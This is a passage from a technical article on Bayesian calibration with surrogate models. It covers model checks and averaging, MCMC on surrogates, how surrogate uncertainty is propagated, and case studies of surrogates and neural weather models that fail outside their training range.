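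The ordinary check is also lenient because it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. The holdout version tests the model on new data. Under standard conditions, its p-values are calibrated, so a correct model gets a p-value below 5% in 5% of cases. But the new data have to come from a region where they could reveal a problem with the model. If we fit the line to the first four measurements and hold out the fifth, it predicts $5.1 \pm 3.1$ at $x = 4$, and the measured 5.6 is well inside that range. If we measured 20 at $x = 10$, only about 1% of the simulated values would be that high.

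Passing a check also does not show that the posterior is right. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) points out that a posterior that has collapsed onto the single best-fitting value can pass perfectly. The shortcut interval of $13.8 \pm 2.0$ is an example, since the best line alone generates artificial data that closely resemble the real measurements. The guide recommends these checks for finding gross misfits quickly.

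Larger data sets make these checks more powerful. With the 100 repeats of each measurement, the standard deviation of $c$ in the artificial data would be 0.027, and the real value of 0.1 would be 3.7 standard deviations from zero. The repeats that made the straight line's interval falsely narrow would also have revealed its poor fit, if the analyst had checked for a bend.

A departure that begins only outside the training range would remain hidden even then.

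### Averaging over several models

An analyst who can't decide between the line and the quadratic can use both. Bayesian model averaging treats the choice of model as one more unknown. If the candidates are $M_1, M_2, \dots$, the combined prediction is

$$p(y_{\text{new}} \mid D) = \sum_k p(y_{\text{new}} \mid M_k, D)\; p(M_k \mid D),$$

and the weight $p(M_k \mid D)$ is proportional to the prior probability of the model times its evidence, $p(D \mid M_k)$. The evidence is the integral that MCMC so conveniently avoids, so the averaging needs an extra calculation. Ting refers to a 1995 review by Kass and Raftery of ways to do it.

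We can compute it exactly for the line and the quadratic. We give the two models equal prior probability, keep the flat priors on height and slope, and give $c$ a normal prior centred on zero. The result depends heavily on the width of that normal prior.

| Prior standard deviation of $c$ | Weight of the quadratic | Averaged 95% interval at $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 4 to 25 |
| 1 | 22% | 0 to 39 |
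| 10 | 3% | 8 to 20 |

In the first row, the weights have hardly moved from 50:50 because the measurement errors hide the small difference between the two curves, as with the formula of Aguilar and colleagues.

The weights shift in the other rows only because the prior has changed. A wide prior spreads the quadratic's probability over strongly bent curves that fit the measurements very poorly, which lowers its average fit. An analyst who chose a completely flat prior on $c$ to be neutral about the bend would rule it out, because the quadratic's weight would fall to zero and the averaged interval would be the straight line's.

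All three averaged intervals reach the true value, though the last one only just. They represent the uncertainty better than the straight line's interval because they include some of the doubt about the shape of the curve. But averaging accounts only for uncertainty between the models on the list. If the analyst had averaged the straight line with a curve that levels off after $x = 4$, both would have fitted the five measurements tolerably, and the combined interval would have moved further from 20.

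## Running MCMC on a surrogate model

The laser simulator takes 20 seconds per run, so an MCMC chain of 100,000 steps would take 23 days. According to *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026), MCMC usually requires up to 10 million runs, which would take more than six years at that speed. Running the chain on a surrogate instead requires only a few dozen or a few hundred simulator runs to train the surrogate.

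In *Bayesian Target-Vector Optimization for Efficient Parameter Reconstruction*, Plock, Andrle and colleagues (2022) use surrogates for optical measurements of nanostructures, where one simulation of light scattering off a sample can take several minutes. They train a Gaussian process for each measured quantity, often hundreds in total, and run MCMC on the trained surrogates.

The surrogate can approximate either the simulator's output or the log-likelihood. A surrogate for the output can sometimes be reused when new measurements arrive. The log-likelihood is convenient because it is a single number however many outputs the simulator has, but small errors in it become large multiplicative errors when the chain converts it back to a probability.

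In both cases the training range is now a region of parameter values, and nothing in the Metropolis step keeps the chain inside it.

### False fits and piled-up posteriors

To see the problem, suppose $x$ in the table of five measurements is an unknown parameter $\theta$, and the five values of $y$ are simulator runs at $\theta = 0$ to 4. The simulator computes $\theta + 0.1\theta^2$. An instrument whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 measures the output as 0, and the prior on $\theta$ is uniform from 0 to 20. The simulator's output increases with $\theta$, so only values of $\theta$ below about 2 fit the measurement.

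The mean predictions of the Gaussian process fitted earlier fall back to nearly 0 by $\theta = 9$. In a chain that uses them, every value of $\theta$ from 9 to 20 appears to fit the reading extremely well. If the chain runs long enough, it will spend about 91% of its time outside the training range. But the simulator returns 20 at $\theta = 10$, which is far from the reading.

Roberts and colleagues describe cutting the prior off at the edges of the training range as a common practical fix. It works if the true value is inside that range. But suppose the prior stops at 4 and the instrument reads 9.6, which is the simulator's output at $\theta = 6$. Even with a perfect surrogate, the posterior is then narrow and wrong, with about 98% of it between 3.5 and 4, because those values give the outputs closest to the reading.

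With one parameter, a plot would show the probability piled up at the edge of the box. The user could then widen the box and run more simulations, unless the edge is a physical limit. The pile-up is easier to miss with a dozen parameters, because the posterior may concentrate in a corner defined by several of them.

### Simulators that fail for some inputs

The training range can also have holes, because some simulators crash or return nonsense for certain parameter values. The surrogate still makes predictions there, based on the successful runs around the hole.

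*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models with Informative Failures* (Marcy and Storlie, 2020) studies this in a simulation of carbon capture, where gas flows up through a bed of particles that absorb carbon dioxide. The model has 14 unknown parameters, most of them describing chemical reactions. Of 471 runs, 136 produced no output. The chemists expected failures at extreme reaction rates but could not say exactly which combinations would cause them.

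Marcy and Storlie used the failures to train a classifier. They assumed that a hidden smooth function of the parameters is positive where the simulator works and negative where it fails, and modeled that function with a Gaussian process. When they left out runs one at a time, the classifier typically predicted success or failure correctly for 91% of them.

They then inferred the parameters as usual, ignoring the failed runs, and applied the classifier to the resulting samples. It almost always classed 28.3% of them as failures. The simulator would probably have produced no output at those parameter values, which looked plausible only because the surrogate had extrapolated.

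In a smaller artificial example, the simulator had one unknown parameter with a true value of 0.4. It was run on a grid of 144 points, and 30 of the runs counted as failures. The classifier always rejected 37% of the samples from the ordinary posterior, although the centre of that posterior was in the region where the simulator worked.

The remedy is to build the classifier into the chain. At each step, the algorithm draws one version of the classifier's hidden function and rejects the proposed point if that function is negative there. Because the draws differ, the excluded region has a soft boundary that reflects uncertainty about where failures begin. In the carbon capture model, this visibly changed the posteriors of three parameters and left the other 11 largely unchanged.

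People who know the simulator should decide whether to exclude the parameter values where it fails. A run may fail for a reason unrelated to whether its parameters are realistic, such as the solver hitting a time limit. Marcy and Storlie cite one study whose researchers trusted their surrogate to extrapolate across failed regions. They also cite a spot-welding model in which 17 of 52 runs failed without any visible pattern. They suggest running the analysis both with and without the failures, since the difference shows how much the answer depends on extrapolation.

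### Carrying the surrogate's uncertainty into the posterior

A surrogate with uncertainty estimates gives a probability distribution over functions that could be the simulator. Let $f$ be one of these functions, $\bar f$ the mean of the distribution, $L(\theta; f)$ the likelihood of the measurements if $f$ were the simulator, and $Z(f)$ the evidence, which is the average of that likelihood over the prior.

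There are three main ways to get a posterior from these functions. Writing $\mathbb{E}_f$ for the average over them, we have

$$p_{\text{mean}}(\theta) = \frac{L(\theta; \bar f)\, p(\theta)}{Z(\bar f)}, \qquad
p_{\text{lik}}(\theta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_f[L(\theta; f)]\, p(\theta)}{\mathbb{E}_f[Z(f)]}, \qquad
p_{\text{post}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_f\!\left[\frac{L(\theta; f)\, p(\theta)}{Z(f)}\right].$$

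Using only the mean prediction, $p_{\text{mean}}$, treats the surrogate as exact. Averaging the likelihood, $p_{\text{lik}}$, accounts for the surrogate's error at each value of $\theta$. The third option, $p_{\text{post}}$, computes a posterior for each possible function and averages the results.

If the surrogate predicts the simulator's output with a normal distribution of mean $\bar f(\theta)$ and variance $v(\theta)$, and the measurement error has variance $\sigma^2$, the averaged likelihood is a normal density with mean $\bar f(\theta)$ and variance $\sigma^2 + v(\theta)$. When the mean prediction misses the measurement by $3\sigma$, the plain likelihood is 0.011 times its value for a perfect fit. If the surrogate's standard deviation is also $3\sigma$, the averaged likelihood is 0.20 times that same value, so the poor fit no longer rules out $\theta$.

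Where the surrogate provides no information, this likelihood becomes flat and the posterior returns to the prior. In the example with the reading of 0, averaging the likelihood lowers the posterior probability that $\theta$ is outside the training range from 91% to about 70%. The prior probability was 80%. Averaging replaces most of the false fit with uncertainty, which is an improvement, but the user still doesn't know where $\theta$ is.

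A surrogate for the log-likelihood behaves very differently. If its prediction has mean $\mu(\theta)$ and standard deviation $s(\theta)$, the average likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_f[L(\theta; f)] = \exp\!\left(\mu(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}s(\theta)^2\right).$$

When the likelihood is averaged over the surrogate's uncertainty, a standard deviation of $s = 5$ in the log-likelihood multiplies the probability by $e^{s^2/2} = e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000. The chain therefore favours regions where the surrogate is more uncertain. Roberts and colleagues show an example in which the Gaussian process fits reasonably well, yet the averaged likelihood puts nearly all of the posterior on the most uncertain point. Averaging whole posteriors instead avoided this, and capping the predicted log-likelihood helped. Replacing the average with a quantile can also help, because a quantile grows with $e^{s}$ instead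 of $e^{s^2/2}$.

The two averages also weight the possible functions differently. Suppose two functions agree equally well with the simulator runs, but one has ten times the evidence of the other because it fits the measurements better. Averaging the posteriors gives each function a weight of 1/2, while averaging the likelihood gives the better-fitting one a weight of 10/11.

That extra weight is deserved if a good fit to the measurements indicates that the surrogate is close to the simulator, but an inaccurate surrogate can also fit the measurements by luck. In *Propagating Surrogate Uncertainty in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026), Roberts, Dietze and Huggins argue for averaging whole posteriors as the baseline. They prove that this gives the distribution with the smallest expected distance from the uncertain posterior, under two common distance measures. It also prevents the measurements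 from changing the user's beliefs about the simulator, which only simulator runs should change.

The drawback is the computation needed to draw a function from the surrogate, run a chain on it and repeat this many times. Drawing a function is simple for a polynomial with uncertain coefficients, but a Gaussian process has no finite list of coefficients to draw, so it needs an approximate algorithm.

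### How much the posterior changes

*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Surrogate-based Bayesian Inference* (Reiser, Aguilar and colleagues, 2023) compares these methods on problems with known answers. In the simplest problem, the simulator is the straight line $y = 0.5 + 2\omega$, and the surrogate is also a straight line, fitted to two simulator runs at $\omega = -0.9$ and $-0.3$. The true value of $\omega$ is $-0.5$, and the measurement is also $-0.5$, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The prior for $\omega$ has a standard deviation of 1.

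Reiser and colleagues controlled how uncertain the surrogate was by assigning different errors to its two training runs. Their formulas give the following standard deviations for the posterior of $\omega$:

| Method | Assigned error 0.1 | Assigned error 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction only | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Averaged likelihood | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| Averaged whole posteriors | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Averaged log-likelihood | 0.05 | 0.03 |

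The choice of method hardly matters when the surrogate's predictions are nearly certain, but when they are very uncertain, using only the mean prediction makes the posterior about 13 times narrower than averaging the likelihood does. The narrow posterior is centred close to the true value because the two runs were in fact exact, but a user who believed the assigned error could not justify that precision.

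Averaging whole posteriors gives the widest result because some of the plausible lines are nearly flat and can match the measurement only at an extreme value of $\omega$. Averaging the likelihood gives these lines little weight because they fit poorly, but averaging whole posteriors gives them full weight. The two methods still agree closely over most of the distribution.

Averaging the log-likelihood makes the posterior narrower as the surrogate gets worse. Reiser and colleagues included this method for comparison and advise against it.

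Their most realistic test used an epidemic model with a population of 763. The unknown parameters were the contact rate (true value 1.6) and the recovery rate (true value 0.4). The surrogate was a fourth-degree polynomial in time and the two rates, with 34 coefficients fitted to only 38 simulator runs. They generated 50 noisy case counts and cut the priors off at the edges of the training range.

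The chain that used a single best estimate of the polynomial produced a compact cloud of samples that missed the true pair of rates. Averaging the likelihood and averaging whole posteriors both produced much wider clouds that covered the true pair. The averaged posteriors came from separate MCMC runs for each of 1,000 possible polynomials, which gave a million samples in total.

The result from one data set could be due to chance, so Reiser and colleagues also repeated a test with an S-shaped simulator 200 times. The surrogate had the same form as the simulator, with four unknown coefficients. With fewer than seven training runs, the posteriors based on a single estimate were overconfident. Those from the two better averages were slightly miscalibrated with five runs and calibrated with six or more. With enough runs, all the methods gave nearly the same answer.

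All of these surrogates were trained on the region that contained the true values, so the tests show what happens when runs are scarce but are less informative about what happens when a chain leaves that region.

### Adding runs where they matter

A wide posterior may accurately reflect the uncertainty, but the user usually wants a narrower one, which requires more simulator runs. Spreading these runs evenly across the parameter space is inefficient because few of them fall where the posterior is concentrated.

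Active learning chooses new runs with the help of the current surrogate. The user starts with a small spread-out set, fits the surrogate, picks the next run or batch of runs, refits and repeats. A simple rule is to run the simulator where the unnormalised posterior is most uncertain, which means choosing the $\theta$ with the largest value of

$$p(\theta)^2\, \text{Var}_f\big[L(\theta; f)\big].$$

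For a log-likelihood surrogate, this variance can become enormous where the surrogate is merely very uncertain, for the same reason that the average likelihood does. Roberts and colleagues report that several researchers prefer the interquartile range, which is much less sensitive to extreme values.

Rules of this kind look at one point at a time and often pick the edges of the box, where a run reveals little about the rest. A more careful rule asks how much uncertainty would remain after each candidate run. The algorithm takes a candidate $\theta_c$ and imagines its outcome $y_c$ using the surrogate's own predictions. It then calculates

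$$A(\theta_c) = \int \mathbb{E}_{y_c}\Big[\text{Var}_f\big(L(\theta; f)\, p(\theta) \,\big|\, \theta_c, y_c\big)\Big]\, d\theta$$

and chooses the candidate with the smallest result. It can compare whole batches in the same way, which suits users who can run many simulations in parallel.

In our example with the reading of 0, running the simulator at $\theta = 10$ would give 20 and remove the false fit there. The Gaussian process would still return to 0 further out, so we would need another run near $\theta = 20$.

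Both rules rely on the surrogate to choose where to run the simulator. If the surrogate wrongly predicts a terrible fit somewhere and reports little uncertainty, neither rule will select a point there. Roberts and colleagues describe a simple safeguard from Kim and Sanz-Alonso, which runs the simulator at two points in each round, one where the estimated posterior is highest and one drawn at random from the prior. The random points will eventually find a missed region, though this may take a long time if the region is small.

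### Checking proposals with the simulator

Delayed acceptance keeps the simulator in the chain but runs it only for proposals that pass a screening with the surrogate.

1. Propose a new value $\theta'$ and compute $a$, the ratio of the surrogate's posterior at $\theta'$ to its posterior at the current value $\theta$. Continue with probability $\min(1, a)$. Otherwise stay at $\theta$ without running the simulator.
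2. Run the simulator at $\theta'$ and compute the exact ratio $b$. Move to $\theta'$ with probability $\min(1, b/a)$.

Dividing by $a$ corrects for the screening. With symmetric proposals, the flow from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is proportional to

$$p(\theta \mid D)\, \min(1, a)\, \min\!\left(1, \frac{b}{a}\right) = p(\theta \mid D)\, \min\!\left(1, \frac{1}{a}\right) \min(a, b),$$

and the flow in the other direction works out to the same expression. The chain therefore satisfies detailed balance for the exact posterior, however inaccurate the surrogate is. At a false good fit, $a$ may be close to 1, but the simulator run gives a $b$ of almost zero and the chain rejects the move.

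The error is harder to correct when the surrogate wrongly predicts a poor fit. If a region is as probable as the current one but the surrogate rates it a million times less probable, only one in a million proposals to move there will pass the screening. A chain of ordinary length would almost certainly miss the region, yet it could still pass every convergence check.

Screening also saves only a limited amount of time. If 30% of 100,000 proposals pass, the chain still needs 30,000 simulator runs. At 20 seconds each, these take a week, compared with 23 days for all 100,000. At five hours each, as with NASA's booster program, they would take 17 years.

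### When the surrogate's uncertainty is wrong

Averaging over a surrogate's uncertainty helps only if that uncertainty is about right. Reiser and colleagues showed this by fitting a fifth-degree polynomial to their S-shaped simulator, which no such polynomial can match. They added an error term for the mismatch but gave it the same size for all inputs. As the number of training runs grew from 10 to 50, the uncertainty about the coefficients shrank while the mismatch remained, and none of the methods stayed calibrated. They suggest letting the error term vary with the inputs, but outside the training range there are no runs from which to estimate it.

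Suppose the instrument reads 20, so the true value of $\theta$ is 10, and the user fits a straight line to the five simulator runs as the surrogate. The line misses the runs by about 0.2, and the user takes this scatter as its error. Using only the mean prediction gives a 95% interval for $\theta$ of 13.0 to 15.8. Averaging the likelihood over the line's uncertainty widens the interval to about 12.7 to 16.5, which still excludes the true value.

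Both intervals are far from the true value, and the correction barely moved them. Averaging whole posteriors would not help either, since every function in the average is a straight line. Running the simulator at $\theta = 14.4$, the middle of the interval, would return about 35 instead of 20.

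## Experiments that test surrogates beyond their training range

A few simulator runs outside the training range can expose errors that no held-out test would find. Verrinder and Markham tried this with their laser surrogate, which they had used to search a million designs. They started from the design with the lowest predicted threshold current, the current at which the laser begins to lase. They increased its waveguide thickness in steps from 80 nm to 1 µm, twice the largest value in the training data, and kept every other layer fixed. Along the way, they compared the surrogate with the simulator.

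The two began to diverge once the waveguide was thicker than 500 nm. For internal loss, a measure of how much light is lost inside the laser, the surrogate got even the direction of the trend wrong as soon as the thickness left the training range, although its $R^2$ on held-out designs had been 0.92. The sweep covers only one design and one input, and varying other inputs might produce smaller or larger errors.

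The search was also a second test, closer to everyday use. It produced 37 designs in which neither threshold current nor internal loss could improve without worsening the other. When Verrinder and Markham simulated all 37, the mean error in threshold current was 3.4%, compared with 1.9% on the held-out designs, and the worst error was 26.5%. These designs were all within the training bounds, though probably near the edges, where they had fewer training examples around them. The surrogate also underestimated both quantities by 2 to 3% on average. A search for low values tends to cause this, because a design whose current the surrogate underestimates is more likely to be selected.

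### Which input leaves the range

Distance outside the training range is a poor guide to the error unless we also know which input is out of range. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* tests this for five inputs. The reactor is a channel between two electrodes, and the surrogate predicts the concentration of a dissolved substance throughout the channel over time. It is physics-informed, meaning that its training penalised violations of the transport equation and boundary conditions and used no simulator outputs. Inside the training range, its mean error relative to a conventional solver was about 1%.

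For each test, the researchers drew one input from above its upper limit and the other four from their usual ranges. At the largest distance, 200%, that input could exceed its limit by up to twice the width of its range.

| Queries | Mean error, as a multiple of the usual in-range error |
|---|---|
| Temperature up to 200% beyond | 1.16 |
| Inlet concentration up to 200% beyond | 1.31 |
| Flow velocity up to 200% beyond | 2.34 |
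| Diffusivity up to 200% beyond | 2.34 |
| Overpotential up to 200% beyond | 27.7 |
| In range, one input near a limit | 1.23 |
| In range, all inputs near a limit | 3.15 |

The overpotential $\eta$ is the extra voltage that drives the reaction. The reaction rate is proportional to $\exp(\alpha F \eta / RT)$, where $T$ is the temperature, $F$ and $R$ are physical constants and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in this reactor. At 300 K, raising $\eta$ from its training limit of 0.3 V to 0.9 V multiplies the exponential by about 110,000. Training enforced the equations only inside the training range, so it did not constrain the network's predictions to follow this growth.

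Temperature is in the denominator of the exponent, so heating the reactor brings the exponent closer to zero. This may be why the error hardly grew even though the test went up to about 950 K.

The error at the far end of each band is probably larger than the average in the table, because each average includes queries just past the limit. Even so, queries in a corner of the training range had a larger average error than queries with a flow velocity far outside it.

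A surrogate can also be more accurate just outside its training range than inside it. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) trained four networks on 80,000 simulated designs of a robot with a flexible backbone that bends when tendons pull on it, then tested them on designs in which every input exceeded its upper training limit by up to 20%. Accuracy rose from about 90% to as much as 97% when inputs were up to 5% beyond the limits. It fell further out, steeply for some networks.

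Frieden and colleagues attribute the rise to larger values of some inputs, which make the backbone stiffer and its shape easier to predict. The bending stiffness of a round rod grows with the fourth power of its radius, so a backbone with a radius at the upper limit is about five times as stiff as one in the middle of the range. The way they generated the designs may also have helped. In the first group, all four tendons had tensions between 5 and 5.25 newtons, whereas in training each tension ranged from 0 to 5. Nearly equal pulls from evenly spaced tendons would largely cancel, leaving the robot almost straight.

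The network with the lowest error on held-out designs inside the training range became the least accurate of the four as the inputs moved further outside it.

### Right choices from wrong values

A surrogate can be useful outside its training range even when its predicted values are wrong, if the user only needs to know which option is best. Pedersen, Ramalho and Andrijauskas (2026) wanted to find the fastest way to run a molecular simulation on a cluster in *How Far Does a Random Forest Generalize from a 54-Run LAMMPS+SPICA Benchmark?* They timed 18 settings three times each and trained a random forest on the 54 runs. Each setting specified how many 128-core nodes to use and how the cores were divided into processes and threads.

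To test extrapolation, they chose a target value of one setting, such as four threads per process, and trained the forest only on runs with smaller values. They repeated this for every combination of the smaller values. Each time, they checked whether the forest picked the fastest configuration at the target value.

It always did for two and four threads, but it failed in all seven combinations for eight threads. It was right at least 93% of the time for up to 128 processes, but 22% of the time for 256 and 59% for 512. For eight nodes, it was right in six of seven combinations.

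The successes, like the failures, are extrapolations, even though a tree can only repeat values from its training data. Eight threads was the fastest setting on both four nodes, where it took 8.3 seconds, and eight nodes, where it took 4.5 seconds. A tree that repeated the four-node time for eight nodes would predict a time 84% too high but still correctly choose eight threads.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the failures to hardware boundaries. Eight threads fill one group of cores on the chip, and 256 processes are too many for a single node. Their timings suggest a simpler explanation for the failure at eight threads:

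| Threads per process | Time on one node (s) | Time on eight nodes (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 14.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 4.5 |

A single node was fastest with one, two or four threads, but eight nodes were faster with eight threads. A forest that carried over the ranking from lower thread counts would choose wrongly at eight. The gap had been narrowing steadily, though, so a method that extrapolates trends might have predicted the reversal. The move from one node to several looks more like a real break in the pattern, because fewer threads were better on one node, while eight threads were best on two or more. The forest failed when predicting two-node runs from single-node runs alone.

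### Copying the structure of the simulator

The most accurate extrapolations in these experiments came from surrogates that imitate the simulator's calculation. Jin, Ravlić and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Models for Linear Response*, studied a program that predicts how an atomic nucleus responds to a disturbance. The program uses the parameters of the nuclear interaction to build a matrix $M$ with 10,000 to 100,000 rows, then computes its eigenvalues, the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Mv = \lambda v$ has a nonzero solution $v$. The eigenvalues give the energies at which the nucleus responds, and the vectors $v$ determine how strongly it responds at each energy.

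Their first surrogate, Emulator 1, does the same with a matrix of up to 13 rows. For the half-life of nickel-80, which they computed for different values of two parameters $g$ and $V$, the matrix is

$$M(g, V) = M_0 + (g - \bar g)\,M_1 + (V - \bar V)\,M_2 ,$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar V$ are the centre of the training range. Fitting determines the entries of $M_0$, $M_1$ and $M_2$. They also predicted the polarizability of ytterbium-180, which measures how strongly the nucleus responds to an electric field. For this they added a term with the same exponential form as in the simulator's equations.

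The entries of the nickel matrix change in straight lines, but its eigenvalues can follow curves. A matrix with two rows shows why this helps. The larger eigenvalue of

$$\begin{pmatrix} \theta & 1 \\ 1 & -\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

is $\sqrt{1 + \theta^2}$. Suppose we know this function only for $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1. Near zero it is close to the quadratic $1 + \theta^2/2$, which gives 13.5 at $\theta = 5$, where the true value is 5.1. If we instead fit the entries of a two-row matrix to exact data, we recover the square-root formula and get the right answer at every $\theta$.

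Jin and colleagues ran the simulator on a grid of 225 parameter combinations for each nucleus. They trained on the 121 combinations inside a rectangle and tested on the 104 around it. For the polarizability, the median error was 0.06 to 0.1% on the training points and 0.2 to 0.5% on the test points, depending on the surrogate and its size. For the half-life, it was 0.02 to 1% on the training points and 0.6 to 3% on the test points. No test point was outside the training range by more than about a third of the range's width, so these results provide little evidence about longer extrapolations.

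Emulator 2, the simpler of the two surrogates, also uses a small matrix, but it fits one eigenvalue directly to the final quantity. Its error was around 10% where the polarizability changes most sharply. For the half-life, its error exceeded 50% in a small region near one corner of the test area, where $g$ is close to zero and $V$ is above 1.5. Enlarging its matrix from five rows to nine reduced the training error but left the test error almost unchanged, a sign of overfitting. Enlarging Emulator 1's matrix from six rows to 13 reduced the test error for both nuclei.

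The difference probably comes from the training data. Emulator 1 learns from the whole curve of response against energy, so each simulator run helps determine many matrix entries, whereas Emulator 2 gets a single number from each run. The right form is not enough if the data don't determine the details, as in the sawtooth example of Rocha and colleagues.

### Forecasting cyclones stronger than any in the training data

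Weather models are a harder test because their inputs describe the entire atmosphere. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, could learn from weak tropical cyclones how strong ones behave. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and cover 1979 to 2015.

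They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms, and prepared five training sets:

- Full contains all the data.
- NoTC leaves out every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removes a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5.
- Rand is the same size as NoTC but keeps the strong cyclones and loses other moments at random.
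- NoWP leaves out strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific.
- NoNA leaves them out only in the North Atlantic.

Rand controls for the amount of training data. If the NoTC networks performed poorly only because they had less of it, the Rand networks would perform just as poorly.

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set, each from a different random start. They tested the networks on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which they treat as Category 5. More than 20 storms in those years were Category 5 by wind speed, but ERA5 represents many of them as weaker. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions, so the five networks trained on each set produced 255 forecasts of each storm.

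Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows the difference most clearly. Its winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. The Full and Rand networks predicted this about a day late, but almost all of their forecasts reached pressures below 970 hPa. All of the NoTC forecasts showed the storm weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with pressure above 980 hPa for the full five days. This corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecasts were wrong.

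The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the NoTC networks had some skill for the first day. After that, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply, and the typical forecast barely fell below 980 hPa, well above the 970 hPa that defines these storms. When forecasts started a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the NoTC networks predicted that it would weaken. None of their forecasts reached the lowest observed pressure. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to diverge.

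The Full and Rand networks also tended to predict storms that were too weak, though by much less. Since these two networks performed about equally well, the smaller amount of data cannot explain the failure of the NoTC networks.

The problem did not show up in standard scores. The NoTC networks had the same average error as the others for global and tropical weather, and they predicted cyclone paths and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms equally well. Category 5 storms are too rare to affect the averages, and their paths depend mainly on large-scale winds that were in all the networks' training data.

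The NoTC training data included pressures below 988 hPa, but never together with the other features of a tropical cyclone. Sun and colleagues had left in storms outside the tropics, which often reach such pressures. Those storms get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones get it from condensing water vapour. In the tropics, wind speed also rises markedly as pressure falls, whereas in the middle latitudes low pressure often comes with light winds.

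Strong cyclones from other oceans were much more useful. The NoWP networks were trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones, but they predicted strengthening for all 13 test storms there, often to well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13, they did about as well as the Full networks. The NoNA networks also predicted strengthening for every test storm in the North Atlantic. These results surprised the researchers because the input implicitly encodes each storm's location, so the networks could have learned separate rules for each ocean. Both groups did worse than the Full networks overall, possibly because their training data had fewer strong storms. The Western Pacific alone accounted for about half of the cyclones removed for NoTC.

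Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic balance in cyclones between the pressure gradient force and the Coriolis and centrifugal forces. Neither the Full nor the NoTC forecasts did within about 200 km of the centre. The Full networks could therefore predict strong storms without this balance, and checking for it would not have distinguished good forecasts from bad ones.

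The experiment covers one network architecture and one kind of extreme weather. Each of the 25 networks took a week to train on four processors, and newer models take more computation to train. Sun and colleagues expect other models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but they did not test any.

### Warnings from distance and disagreement

The simplest way to warn of an unreliable prediction is to compare the query with the training inputs. Checking each input against its training limits would have flagged the laser sweep at 500 nm, but it would have missed the design whose predicted threshold current was off by 26.5% and every reactor query in the corners of the range. It would also have flagged the robots just past the limits, which the networks predicted better than usual, and nuclear parameters where the error was below 1%.

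A convex-hull check handles combinations of inputs better, but it treats all points outside the hull alike. In the cluster experiment, a held-out setting with four threads and one with eight were both outside the hull, and the forest chose correctly only for the one with four. Distance measures how unfamiliar a query is, but the error also depends on how the simulator behaves there.

Another common warning sign is disagreement among surrogates trained from different random starts. This works if the data leave the surrogates free to differ outside the training range, but surrogates that share an assumption can all be wrong together. For the five measurements, all the smallest-weight ReLU networks predict 15.8 at $x = 10$, so an ensemble of them would show no disagreement even though the true value is 20. The NoTC forecasts of Hurricane Lee ran each of five separately trained networks from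 51 starting conditions, and all 255 forecasts were wrong in the same direction.

Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, try to learn from data how error grows with unfamiliarity. Their method, also called GeoQ, estimates the error of an existing surrogate at a query $x$ as

$$\hat E(x) = \bar E(x) + g(\psi(x)) .$$

The first term is the surrogate's average error at the training points nearest to the query. The second is a nonnegative correction that depends on $\psi(x)$, which encodes how sparse the data are around the query and the direction and distance to it from those points.

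GeoQ fits the correction to examples of extrapolation with known errors. To create these examples, it divides the training data into clusters, leaves out one cluster at a time, trains a temporary surrogate on the rest and records the surrogate's errors on the missing cluster. A small network then learns $g$ from these errors. Its training penalises an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so that the estimate should exceed the true error about 95% of the time.

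GeoQ also reports whether the estimate is reliable. It measures how far $\psi(x)$ is from its nearest neighbours among the values of $\psi$ from the temporary surrogates. If this distance is larger than the corresponding distance for 95% of those values, GeoQ flags the query as unsupported.

Nguyen and colleagues compared GeoQ with other methods, including an ensemble, a Gaussian process and conformal prediction, on several problems. In the simplest, they trained a surrogate on a wavy curve between 0.25 and 0.75 and tested it between 0 and 1. Others included a chaotic equation and a ten-day weather forecast. They measured coverage, the share of test values whose true error stayed within the estimated bound, with a target of about 95%. For the ensemble and the Gaussian process, the bound is 1.96 standard deviations. Conformal prediction sets its bound from the errors on held-out examples,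 which works for queries that resemble those examples.

| Method | Coverage, wavy curve | Correlation with true error, wavy curve | Coverage, chaotic equation | Coverage, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 49% | 0.98 | 72% | 68% |
| Conformal prediction | 49% | none (constant bound) | 84% | 92% |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 0.80 | 72% | not tested |
| GeoQ | 80% | 0.99 | 87% | 90% |

Half of the test points on the wavy curve were inside the training range, so a method that covered every point inside and none outside would have 50% coverage. The ensemble and conformal prediction each had about 50%. The ensemble's disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the true error, so it showed where the predictions were getting worse, but it greatly understated by how much. The Gaussian process replaced the neural network as the surrogate and fitted this smooth curve far more accurately,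 so its perfect coverage is not directly comparable with the other methods' coverage.

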